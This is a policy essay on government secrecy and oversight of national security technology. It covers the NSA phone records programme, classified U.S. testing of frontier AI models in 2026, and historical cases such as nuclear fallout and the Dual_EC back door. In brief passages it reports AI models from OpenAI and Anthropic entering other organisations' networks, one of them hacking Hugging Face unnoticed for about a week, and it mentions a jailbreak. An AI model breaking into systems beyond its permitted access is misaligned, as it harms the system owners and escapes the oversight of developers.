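After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls on the President's authority alone. The records showed which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what people said. In May 2006 the surveillance court approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones they would need. The collection continued with the court's approval until 2015.

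The judges renewed their approval roughly every 90 days. They required analysts to search only for numbers with a reasonable suspicion of a link to terrorism, but relied on the NSA to tell them whether analysts did so. In January 2009 the government admitted that the agency had been running an automatic alert list on which fewer than 2,000 of almost 18,000 numbers met the standard. The NSA said that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked. The court restricted the programme for several months and then allowed it to resume. It did not write a full opinion explaining why the collection was legal until August 2013.

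Some members of Congress knew how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. The executive branch briefed the intelligence and judiciary committees and offered a classified paper for other members to read before votes to renew the law. In 2011 the House intelligence committee did not pass that offer on to the rest of the House, so many representatives voted without knowing what they were renewing. That year Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn of the interpretation, but he could not tell them what it was.

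On 12 March 2013 Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly". Everyone on the committee who knew about the phone records could tell that the answer was false. Wyden's office had sent the question the day before and afterwards gave Clapper's office a chance to correct the reply, but neither Clapper nor Wyden corrected it in public. Clapper later apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had been thinking of a different programme.

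Less than three months later, on 5 June, the Guardian published a court order, leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' records. The order forbade Verizon to reveal the order's existence. In August, the surveillance court said that no company that had received such an order had ever challenged its legality.

PCLOB had played almost no part until then. It had no members from 2008 to 2012, and the Senate had confirmed its full-time chair only a month before the leak. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, had told Congress that the agency's surveillance programmes had helped to prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. Outsiders could not examine that claim, but the board could read the case files, and it tested the claim publicly, which no other overseer had done. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no instance involving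 a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records had helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

Three of the five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The other two disagreed about the law and gave more weight to the reassurance the records could provide, such as evidence that a foreign plot had no contacts in the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015. It left the records with the phone companies, required the government to ask for specific ones, and ordered officials to review the surveillance court's significant opinions for declassification.

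The court, several committees and the companies had known about the programme for years. Secrecy rules kept them from disclosing it, and the judges and many members of Congress also thought it was lawful or useful. PCLOB's work suggests that a body with security clearance can settle a factual dispute about secret evidence in terms the public can use. The board's inquiry prompted the declassification of more than 100 facts, according to its chair, writing in Lawfare. But the board opened that inquiry after a leak had already revealed the programme's existence.

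### The double black box

In her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, Deeks argues that AI will weaken all these overseers further. The title refers to two kinds of opacity. Secrecy rules hide national security decisions from outsiders, and if an AI system contributed to a decision, even the officials who used it may be unable to explain how it reached its recommendation. Overseers who are allowed to see the secrets may therefore still not get that explanation.

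Deeks describes the effects on each group in *Losing public law values*, an excerpt published by the Miller Center. Government lawyers will find it hard to trace what data a contractor used to train a system, and so to tell whether anyone obtained it unlawfully. Engineers gain influence and lawyers lose it, because engineers decide which outcomes a system should favour. Congressional committees have long had trouble with complex technology, even when they have access to the programme. Judges seldom hear such cases and tend to defer to the executive when they do. If something goes wrong, the blame may lie with the official, the programmer or the company that supplied the data, and officials can classify the evidence that would show which. Deeks calls this problem "double unaccountability".

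She writes about AI that agencies use, such as software that picks out possible targets in drone footage. In the government's tests of frontier models, the AI itself is under investigation. But the second box exists there too, because nobody can read a model's abilities directly from its internal workings. Testers infer them from what the model does. A committee that receives a Top Secret report saying a model stayed below the threshold still has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out its abilities.

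A defender of the existing overseers could reply that they have never needed to see inside a decision-maker's mind. Judges accept breath tests for alcohol without following the chemistry, because they can ask for calibration records and error rates. In some ways an AI system is easier to examine than an official. An investigator can run the same case a thousand times, change one detail and see whether the answer changes, and the system can log all its inputs and outputs. The phone records case also supports this reply, since it involved no AI and the overseers who stayed silent already knew the main facts.

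The reply is convincing for routine uses that produce many results to count, but much weaker for rare events, such as a warning of an attack, where there may be too few cases to calculate an error rate. It also assumes that overseers have the system, the logs and someone who knows how to use them, which few do. The misleading reports to the surveillance court between 2006 and 2009 show how badly an agency can misunderstand its own systems, even without AI, and how long judges can go without noticing. The second box therefore seems a smaller obstacle than Deeks's metaphor implies, if overseers get access and technical staff. At present it adds to an existing weakness, because a committee without engineers cannot tell a good test from a bad one.

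Deeks proposes making officials report to Congress on AI, but Patel raises a practical difficulty. Existing reports cover separate events, such as a covert operation or the sending of troops into combat. An AI system may run all day, and legislators would have to decide which of its thousands of outputs officials should report. Model tests fit the existing process better because each has a subject, a date and a result. Officials could report each test to a committee without redesigning that process.

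Patel is more optimistic about how much the government could publish. Officials have released redacted surveillance court opinions about programmes that had been entirely secret, and she infers that agencies could disclose more about their AI than people assume. The comparison works for disclosing legal reasoning and whether an agency obeyed its rules. It is less helpful for a benchmark, because a benchmark might show someone how to do something dangerous, which a redacted court opinion rarely does.

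### The problem with relying on leaks

If overseers cannot speak and courts defer, the public may learn of wrongdoing only when someone breaks the rules. The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that giving more secrets to Congress or the courts does not solve the problem, because they have to do much of their work in secret and citizens then cannot tell whether they are doing it well. Officials who leak are an alternative check, but nobody elects them and they may have a partisan or personal motive. They also choose which documents the public sees, so readers cannot know whether the missing ones would change the story.

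Sagar thinks an official may be justified in disclosing clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing if the disclosure does no disproportionate harm and goes no further than necessary, and if the official is willing to be named. Snowden identified himself within days, and the Verizon order was strong evidence of a programme that a majority of PCLOB later judged unlawful. But he also gave journalists a large amount of material on foreign intelligence that had nothing to do with Americans' phone calls. Disclosing the Verizon order is therefore much easier to defend on Sagar's conditions than the leak as a whole.

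Most of what the public knows about the American review of AI models came from leaks. The anonymous sources fail Sagar's last condition, but their leaks caused little obvious harm because they were about rules, not attack methods. A tester who thought the NSA had cleared a dangerous model would face a harder choice, because the best evidence would be the test itself. Publishing an account without the test would be safer, but readers would have to trust the tester.

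Deeks suggests AI may make leaks a weaker check as well. The court order Snowden leaked was four pages long, and any reader could understand it. A file of model scores would mean little to a journalist without an expert to explain how the testers got them, and few people have the knowledge to notice that something is wrong. Laws that protect officials who report through approved channels could make leaks less necessary, but they depend on the same inspectors general and committees.

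### Congress asks about frontier models

On 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials about the government's treatment of advanced AI models. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. The senators could then quote the answer in public and discuss any annex in private.

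The letter also describes the export controls on Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department allowed Mythos 5 back for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the rest of the controls on 30 June. The senators say the controls were originally imposed over an undisclosed concern that officials later called a narrow jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards).

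The letter contains nine questions. Several ask for the kind of public rules that Thompson's account of democratic secrecy requires, including the standards for deciding that a model is a national security risk, who decides, and how a company can appeal. One asks whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking. Another asks how the administration records the changes it asks companies to make to their models, including informal requests. That question matters because FOIA requests cannot obtain instructions that were never written down.

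None of the senators' nine questions is about what the tests found. The senators argue mainly that unpredictable restrictions will drive customers towards Chinese models, and they want rules that companies can plan around. An administration could answer every question without telling the public whether any particular model was dangerous.

Warner's signature is the most telling because, as vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, he has some of the best access in Congress to the NSA's work. Yet the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called the standards opaque. He may not have seen them, or he may have seen them and wanted officials to commit themselves in public. Outsiders cannot tell which, because he could not describe a classified briefing if he had received one.

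The 30 days ran out in early September, and the administration does not appear to have published a reply. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking officials how far industry had influenced the text, which was still unreleased. The AI companies that saw a draft had sent their edits in late July (Fortune, 2026, citing Politico). According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, the companies wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. The companies under review had therefore changed the rules before the senators who oversee the reviewers sent their questions.

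Republicans also made inquiries, mostly about the companies. On 5 August Senator Jim Banks sent Treasury Secretary Bessent questions about federal oversight of unreleased models, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had entered other organisations' networks (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of the OpenAI incident in September. Later in the autumn Republican Mike Rounds joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in a letter urging Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force and Michael Kratsios to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

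In mid-September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They pointed out that OpenAI was unaware for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and wrote that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" of such incidents. The House was about to leave for a recess lasting through the midterm elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

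Letters like these cannot force anyone to answer. Committees can compel answers with subpoenas, but they may get further with the companies than with the NSA. A company's account of what its model did is generally unclassified, so a committee could publish much of it. The public might therefore learn more about a dangerous model from Hawley's investigation than from the intelligence committees, even if the members of those committees know more.

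### An overseer's toolkit from OpenAI

On 18 August, two weeks after the senators' letter, OpenAI promised government oversight bodies in democracies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). Over the following year, it also plans to pilot tools that let authorised reviewers examine the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including what officials typed in, what the system answered and which other software the system used.

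The offer addresses a real shortage. Small teams cannot read millions of machine-generated records by hand, and tools for tracing how a system contributed to a decision would help with Deeks's second black box. The sum is also large for the field, at half of CAISI's annual budget. OpenAI says that it does not oversee the government and should not, that reviewers will keep control of their evidence and findings, and that the tools will work with other companies' models where feasible.

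OpenAI still has a conflict of interest. It sells AI to the government, including for national security work, so some of the decisions under review will involve its own models. An inspector general trained by OpenAI might then use its software to decide whether one of its systems had misled an analyst. That review could go wrong without any tampering, because training naturally covers the failures that the trainer knows about and considers important, and a model may share blind spots with the system it is checking. The credits are also useful only for OpenAI's products, and a small office that builds its procedures around those products will find it expensive to switch.

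An oversight body could reduce these risks by checking OpenAI's systems with a competitor's model and having independent engineers test the tools first. It would be better still if Congress paid for the work, so that no overseer owed its equipment to a company it might have to criticise. The programme covers AI that governments use, and would not give a committee access to what the NSA or CAISI had found about OpenAI's own models.

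## Earlier cases of withheld technical findings

A secret test result on an AI model is closer to a secret about a physical danger, which people could guard against if they knew of it, than to the phone records programme, which was a secret about what the government was doing. American officials have hidden such dangers before, and archives that opened later record what the officials knew and, in some cases, why they stayed silent.

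### Fallout in the milk

In the 1950s the United States exploded about 90 nuclear bombs above ground in Nevada. The explosions released iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine that settled on pastures, passed from grazing cows into milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it. Children received the highest doses because they drank more milk and had smaller thyroids. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity about every eight days, so a family could have avoided most of the dose from a test by drinking powdered milk for a few weeks, but only if they were warned immediately.

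The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear tests, knew early that fallout could cross the country. *Let Them Drink Milk* (Ortmeyer and Makhijani, 1997) draws on the commission's records and published research to describe what happened. Fallout from the first atomic bomb, tested in New Mexico in July 1945, contaminated corn husks over 1,000 miles away in Indiana, and packing material made from the husks fogged Kodak's X-ray film. After the first Nevada test in January 1951, Geiger counters at Kodak's plant in Rochester, New York, read 25 times normal. Kodak threatened to sue, and the AEC agreed to tell the company about future tests in advance. It later gave the photographic industry maps and forecasts of contamination.

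Dairy farmers and parents received no such forecasts. At a 1997 hearing, Senator Tom Harkin, who drank local milk as a boy in an Iowa fallout hot spot, complained that the government had "protected rolls of film, but not the lives of our kids" (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Testing at Nevada Test Site, 1950-60* (1998)).

By 1955 the danger from milk was clear to specialists. In 1953 researchers at the government's Hanford site fed iodine-131 to sheep and studied their milk. A dairy journal warned the next year that iodine released in a nuclear accident could reach people through milk. A paper for a 1955 United Nations conference argued that the permitted level of iodine-131 in air was 10,000 times too high for grazing land. Anyone could read the journal and the conference paper, but the public had neither the government's own measurements nor any official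 advice connecting the science to the tests.

The AEC consistently denied that the public was in danger, and official monitoring was unlikely to show otherwise. In St. George, Utah, the Public Health Service sampled a carton of milk from a shop, although most people in the area drank milk from their own cows. One of its monitors said years later that the laboratory's chemical treatment had removed any iodine before the measurement.

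Officials who deny a danger do not have to explain their silence about it, but they left some evidence of their reasons. In March 1958 the AEC's information director sought agreement to delay a book on the Marshall Islanders whom an American test had irradiated. His memo, *Publication of Book on Medical Effects of Irradiation of Marshallese* (Salisbury, 1958), refers to a possible "adverse effect on world opinion" during the next round of tests. In 1962, after Utah and Minnesota had decided to keep contaminated milk off the market, the Federal Radiation Council, whose members included the AEC's chairman and the Secretary of Defense, declared that its own guidelines should not apply to fallout without further study. The council's chairman later told Congress that diverting the milk would have caused malnutrition.

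Senator Harry Reid of Nevada offered a more charitable explanation in 1997, saying that well-meaning scientists and leaders had assured themselves that the risk was negligible. That may be true of the first tests, but it is harder to believe of the later ones, when the AEC already had research on milk and was still sending forecasts to film manufacturers.

In 1962 Harold Knapp, an AEC scientist, estimated that a single 1953 test might have given children in St. George a thyroid dose of 120 to 440 rad (a unit of radiation dose). Harkin said federal standards for nuclear power plants required protective action at 15 rad. The AEC tried to suppress Knapp's report, then released it with a committee's warning about its conclusions. Knapp also testified at House hearings in 1979, where he blamed fallout for the deaths of sheep near the test site, according to Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA*.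 The subcommittee reported in 1980 that the government had known of the hazard and failed to protect people living downwind (Good, *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs*).

Congress ordered a study in 1982 of thyroid doses from radioactive iodine released by nuclear tests, and the National Cancer Institute published it 15 years later. The study found that American children had received 6 to 14 rad on average, compared with the 0.2 to 0.4 reported to Congress in 1959. The institute had preliminary results about four years before publication and said it had held them back because the report was unfinished. A congressional investigation found that the institute's researchers had substantially delayed the release, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *National Cancer Institute's Management of Radiation Studies*. The Cold War was over by then, so national security cannot explain this part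 of the delay. The institute estimated that the iodine could have caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. The delay mattered more because most thyroid cancers are treatable and doctors could have started screening people earlier.

People who had lived downwind of atomic tests sued the US government. A trial judge found the government negligent, but an appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law protected it from suits over its officials' policy choices (The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Atomic Fallout Cases*). Congress created a compensation programme in 1990.

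### The plutonium injections

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb project injected plutonium into 18 people to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. The results helped set safety procedures for workers who handled the metal, but the patients could expect no benefit.

President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in January 1994 to investigate this and other studies. *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter of the committee's 1995 report, describes what happened to a paper on two of the patients. In December 1946 a senior medical officer recommended declassifying it. Two months later an AEC declassification officer objected that its cold scientific tone would have "a very poor effect on the public" and that the experimenters might face "a devastating lawsuit". The AEC had no documents showing that the patients had consented. It reclassified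 the paper in March 1947.

Under a memo of 17 April 1947, officials were to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", in the transcription by the blogger Valtin (2012). That July, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that releasing the plutonium papers would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused, because doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

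In two letters that year, the AEC's general manager also set better rules for future research, requiring that patients consent and that the research offer them some hope of benefit. The AEC then allowed old experiments to be declassified only if they had met these conditions, so the patients whom doctors had treated worst were the least likely to find out. The letters barely circulated, even among AEC researchers.

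The Atomic Energy Commission said publicly that secrecy should cover only national security. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials privately cited public relations and legal liability as well, and that some of the rules they followed were themselves secret. Those secret rules clearly breached Thompson's condition that the rules for keeping secrets should be public. Presidential orders have limited classification to national security since 1951, but officials found other ways to withhold information. Some told researchers that material was unclassified but should still be kept from the press. Scientists who collected the bones of stillborn infants to measure fallout used a cover story.

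The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments noted that from about 1950 officials seldom classified research on human subjects, and that doctors published some of it in medical journals. However, a full 1950 report on the plutonium injections was unavailable to the public until 1971, when the Atomic Energy Commission downgraded it so that it could be released to people who asked for it, though few would have known to ask.

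The wider public learned of the injections in late 1993, first from press reports and then from the government. On 7 December Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed them along with 204 secret nuclear tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure* (1993). The Soviet Union had collapsed, and O'Leary wanted to win back public confidence in her department. Her decision shows how much disclosure can depend on one official. For decades, by the AEC's own scientists' account, there had been no national security grounds for classifying the injections, but nobody with the power to release the full story had chosen to.

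The Clinton administration opened its records to the committee and changed the rules that had kept documents secret for longer than necessary. Some of the history could not be recovered because officials had kept poor records. The committee, quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), judged that the radiation had probably done less physical harm than the harm that secrecy and later dishonesty had done to individuals, communities and the government. The two harms can't be measured on one scale, but the committee reached this judgement after a year and a half with the records and witnesses.

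### The random number standard

Encryption software uses a random number generator to make keys that nobody can guess. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. The NSA had contributed two of them, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

Dual_EC relies on two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. On such a curve it is easy to multiply a point by a large number, but practically impossible to recover the number from the result. At each step the generator holds a secret number, s. It outputs most of the digits of sQ and uses sP to make its next secret number. If somebody chose P and Q at random, the output gives away nothing useful. But a designer could pick Q first and then set P = dQ, where d is a number that only the designer knows. The designer could rebuild sQ from the output by guessing the few missing digits,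 then multiply it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

This reveals the generator's next secret number, which is enough to compute all its later output. The designer would have a back door into any system that used the generator with those points.

The NSA had supplied the points P and Q. In 2005 the industry committee that drafted the standard, whose members included NIST, learned that whoever chose the points could have built such a back door. The committee and NIST then let users generate their own points, but still recommended the NSA's. In 2006 researchers found another flaw, a slight bias in the output. Discarding more digits would have fixed the bias and made the guessing step impractical. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

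In 2007 the researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicized the possible back door in Dual_EC, and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about it in Wired. NIST told Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. In September 2013, press reports based on Snowden's documents described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence technical standards. Within days NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and it withdrew the algorithm the following April.

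It is not certain that the NSA built a back door, but if it did, it had an obvious reason to stay silent, because a back door works only while its targets do not know about it. NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to review what had happened, and they recruited seven experts. One of them, Edward Felten, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built a back door. Another, Steven Lipner of Microsoft, wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had confirmed the allegations.

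The experts had little doubt that NIST had made mistakes. According to VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST had no staff with expertise in elliptic curves when it adopted the algorithm, which the Defense Department was already using. NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether a standard should include an algorithm that could have one. NIST could have generated new points at random in a public ceremony, so that users would not have needed to trust the NSA or NIST.

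The damage to users is hard to establish. More than 50 validated products included Dual_EC, and some versions of a popular software library used it by default. But FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that Dual_EC was not widely used, because many experts had long distrusted it. NIST's reputation suffered more visibly, because other countries and private companies follow its standards voluntarily.

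VCAT told NIST to hire more specialists and work more openly. It also said that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it when necessary. A law required NIST to consult the NSA, and VCAT recommended that NIST seek changes to this requirement where it hindered NIST's independence.

This history matters for AI because CAISI is part of NIST. A model that is good at hacking threatens American networks but could also help the NSA break into foreign ones, so the agency now has two interests in it, as it did in encryption. There is no public evidence that the NSA has slanted an AI result for this reason. If it did, a small office without access to the classified benchmark would be even less able to notice than NIST was in 2006.

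### A warning given in time

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, where Britain made plutonium for its bombs. The fire released between 16,200 and 27,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine, according to Ortmeyer and Makhijani. British officials had the same reasons for silence as the AEC, since the plant's military work was secret and bad publicity could have threatened it. But within days they announced the danger and ordered farmers across 200 square miles to pour away their milk.

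The government paid the farmers for the milk and lifted the ban after several weeks, when most of the iodine had decayed. Britain went on making plutonium and building nuclear power stations. The warning cost some money and caused some embarrassment, but it was not followed by any of the disasters that officials often predict when they argue against disclosure.

The Windscale and American cases are unusually comparable because both involved iodine-131 reaching people through milk in the same decade. The Nevada tests released about 150 million curies of iodine-131, more than 5,000 times as much as Windscale. That ratio overstates the difference in local exposure, because the American fallout spread across a continent over several years. Even so, children in the 24 most contaminated American counties received average doses of 27 to 112 rad, and the federal government never ordered anyone to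 dump milk.

The Windscale contamination was also easier to disclose, because the government could not have farmers destroy their milk without telling them why. However, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan worried that the full inquiry report into the fire would harm nuclear cooperation with the United States, so he published a shorter account, and the full report became public only in 1988. The people at risk got the conclusion and the advice they needed at once, but the technical account of the causes was withheld for 30 years. The same approach would suit many AI findings, though the delay at Windscale also protected the government from criticism.

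### What the cases have in common

| Secret | Officials had strong warning signs by | Public received an official account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout in American milk | 1955 | 1997, with doses by county | 42 years |
| Plutonium injections | 1947 | 1993 | 46 years |
| Possible back door in Dual_EC | 2005 | 2013 | 8 years |
| Contaminated milk near Windscale | October 1957 | October 1957 | Days |
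| Causes of the Windscale fire | October 1957 | 1988 | 30 years |

In the American cases, people outside the responsible agency, or scientists inside it, had seen the problem well before the official account. Shumow and Ferguson published their findings, but this did not settle the matter, because officials could answer that there was no proof, and only they held the documents that would have supplied it. Each official account came after something changed the officials' position, such as an order from Congress, a new energy secretary or a leak.

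Some insiders benefited from information that others didn't have. Film manufacturers could buy clean packaging, and laboratories used the plutonium data to protect their staff. The American review of AI models also gives selected partners an early chance to defend themselves. Early access makes sense when a flaw needs repairing before attackers learn of it, but dairy farmers could have acted on a weather map as well as film manufacturers could.

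These cases cannot show how often officials hide dangers for bad reasons. Historians and inquiries study the secrets that came out, and a justified secret that ends without controversy does not prompt a presidential committee. The cases do show that officials can withhold findings for decades without justification, despite classification rules and good intentions.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

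In the American cases, the government had created the danger itself. It exploded the bombs, paid the doctors and very probably built the back door, so telling the truth meant admitting fault and inviting lawsuits. With AI, the government is testing somebody else's product, and an agency that announces a dangerous result can look diligent. Officials should therefore be less worried about embarrassment, unless their agency has already cleared the model. They may still want to protect an industry they are promoting or keep a tool for their own use. They face a similar choice with flaws in ordinary software, and use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the manufacturer.

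Companies also hold much of the evidence about AI. The Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors controlled most of the fallout data, and in 1993 the Energy Secretary could order the archives opened. No official can do that with a developer's internal tests. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover them, and automatic declassification after 25 years does not apply to a company's files, so an AI company's findings may not come out the way the plutonium injections did. But a government that withholds findings about a model cannot count on others to stay silent, because the developer, its hired evaluators and its customers may each know some of them.

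A secret about what a leading AI model can do may also be out of date within a year, much sooner than the older secrets were. Thyroid cancers can appear decades after a dose of radiation, so the fallout data were still useful to patients in 1997. If open-weight models stay about eight months behind the frontier, as CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be, secrecy about an ability delays attackers for months at most, and a warning to hospitals and power companies loses its value just as quickly. A 40-year delay is unlikely with AI, but a ten-month delay could leave a hospital unprepared when a free model becomes capable of the same attack.

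Outsiders can also check more than they could in the 1950s. After heavy rain in April 1953, students in a chemistry class near Albany, New York, measured radiation up to 1,000 times normal with Geiger counters. They could detect the fallout but could not determine how it was affecting children in Idaho. Researchers today can run thousands of tests on a released AI model, and if officials falsely called it harmless, somebody would probably prove them wrong within weeks.

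That check is weaker for closed models, whose safeguards hide part of what they can do, and it doesn't work for unreleased models. Dual_EC is the closest parallel. Anyone could read the algorithm and prove that a back door was possible, but only the people who chose its elliptic curve points knew whether they had kept the secret number needed to use it.

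## What secrecy and disclosure do to public trust

Few people who worry about a new AI model will read a test report on it. Most will have an official's assurance, a news story or nothing at all. But people can infer something even from an agency's silence if they know how it usually acts when it has findings.

### What silence tells a citizen

Suppose an agency has tested 100 models and found a serious risk in 20 of them. It publishes 18 of those 20 findings and never announces a clean result. The public hears nothing about the other 82 models, two of which are dangerous. Someone who hears nothing about a particular model can therefore put the chance that it is dangerous at 2 in 82, or about 2%, down from 20%.

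To put this generally, let p be the probability that a test finds a serious risk, and d the probability that the agency publishes such a finding. The agency says nothing when it holds back a dangerous finding, which has probability p(1 − d), and whenever the result is clean, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd, so:

risk after silence = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 0.2, the risk after silence is about 0.02 when d is 0.9 and 0.11 when d is 0.5. When d is 0, the risk stays at 0.2, because people learn nothing from the silence of an agency that never publishes.

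Most press offices also like to announce good news. Let g be the probability that the agency publishes a clean result. Silence now covers the dangerous findings it withheld and the clean ones it did not bother to announce:

risk after silence = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

Consider an agency that tests 100 AI models and finds 20 of them dangerous. If it publishes 90% of its clean results and 10% of its dangerous ones, it withholds 18 dangerous results and 8 clean ones. A tested model with no published result then has an 18/26 chance of being dangerous, or about 69%.

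| Chance of publishing a dangerous finding (d) | Chance of publishing a clean one (g) | Risk after silence, if it was 0.2 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

An agency's silence is reassuring if it is more likely to disclose dangerous findings than benign ones, alarming if it is more likely to disclose benign ones, and uninformative if it is equally likely to disclose either. An agency that answers every Freedom of Information Act request with "neither confirm nor deny" is deliberately keeping the two chances equal.

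The arithmetic assumes that the agency tested the model and has had time to publish, that its results are right and that it does not lie. It also assumes that the citizen knows p, d and g, which outsiders have to guess. The American review casts doubt even on whether the agency tested the model. If the agency in the last row of the table had tested only 50 of the 100 models, and nobody outside knew which, it would be silent about 63 models, 19 of them dangerous. The risk after silence would be 0.30 instead of 0.69. Officials who withhold the names of participating companies therefore also make their silence harder to interpret.

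Two people who both put a risk at 20% can also draw opposite conclusions when officials stay silent about it. Someone who thinks officials would surely have raised the alarm lowers the estimate to 2%, while someone who thinks they publish only flattering results raises it to 69%. Both are reasoning correctly from different assumptions about the officials.

Officials can also reveal a finding by what they do. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 publicly showed that something had worried the government. If officials examined another model and took no such step, that is mild evidence that they found nothing as bad. CAISI's publications are less informative. Its reports since late 2024 have covered Chinese models, so d and g both seem close to zero for unreleased American models.

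### Why good news usually comes out

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers for free. Both concluded that buyers should expect the worst from a seller who stays silent.

Suppose five developers' safeguards score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 in an independent test, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If no developer publishes its score, customers assume the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 30, so the one with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes. The developer with 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, but customers can work out its score anyway.

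The argument breaks down if disclosure is costly. Suppose publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 25 points. The two best developers still publish. The developer with 50 would end up with 25 if it published, but customers rate a silent developer at 30, so it stays silent along with the two worst. Customers then know only that a silent developer has somewhere from 10 to 50 points.

Classification bars officials from publishing a test result whether it is clean or alarming, so the best model looks the same as the worst. Citizens who read official silence about a classified test as a confession are misapplying Grossman and Milgrom's argument, which requires that whoever holds the information be free to disclose it. The argument also fails when the audience does not know that the seller has any information, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. People cannot hold a company's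 silence against it if they don't know that a test took place, which is another reason why deep secrets are worse than shallow ones.

The argument could apply to companies in the American review because they have something to sell, whereas an agency does not and may have no wish to look good on any particular test. Executive Order 14409 lets the government attach nondisclosure terms to early access, and outsiders do not know whether those terms stop a company from announcing its own result. If companies may speak, a developer whose safeguards held would have reason to say so, and the public could start to wonder about those that said nothing. The incentive is less clear for the threshold itself, since some developers might be proud to say that the NSA considers their model powerful enough to be dangerous.

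People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In laboratory games run by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, players with low numbers often kept quiet, and the other players guessed too high. A busy citizen who hears nothing about an AI model has less reason to think through what the silence means than these players, who had money at stake and a simple rule to learn.

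### What the word "secret" does to a claim

Officials sometimes say they have secret evidence without showing it. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested how people treat information labeled secret. They proposed that people use a heuristic, or mental shortcut, and assume that secret information must be good information.

In the first of three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In the second, people rated State Department and National Security Council documents as better when they were labeled secret. *Do You Wanna Know a Secret*, a New York Times article by the researchers, describes an experiment with two real policy papers from 1995 on whether America should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries.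 Both papers had long been public under the Freedom of Information Act. The researchers also found that people thought a decision was wiser when they believed officials had based it on secret information rather than the same information made public.

Officials classify too much for a secrecy marking to be a good guide to the quality of information. People still have some reason to use it as a shortcut, because agencies do try to protect their most valuable intelligence, and a spy's report may contain something that no newspaper has.

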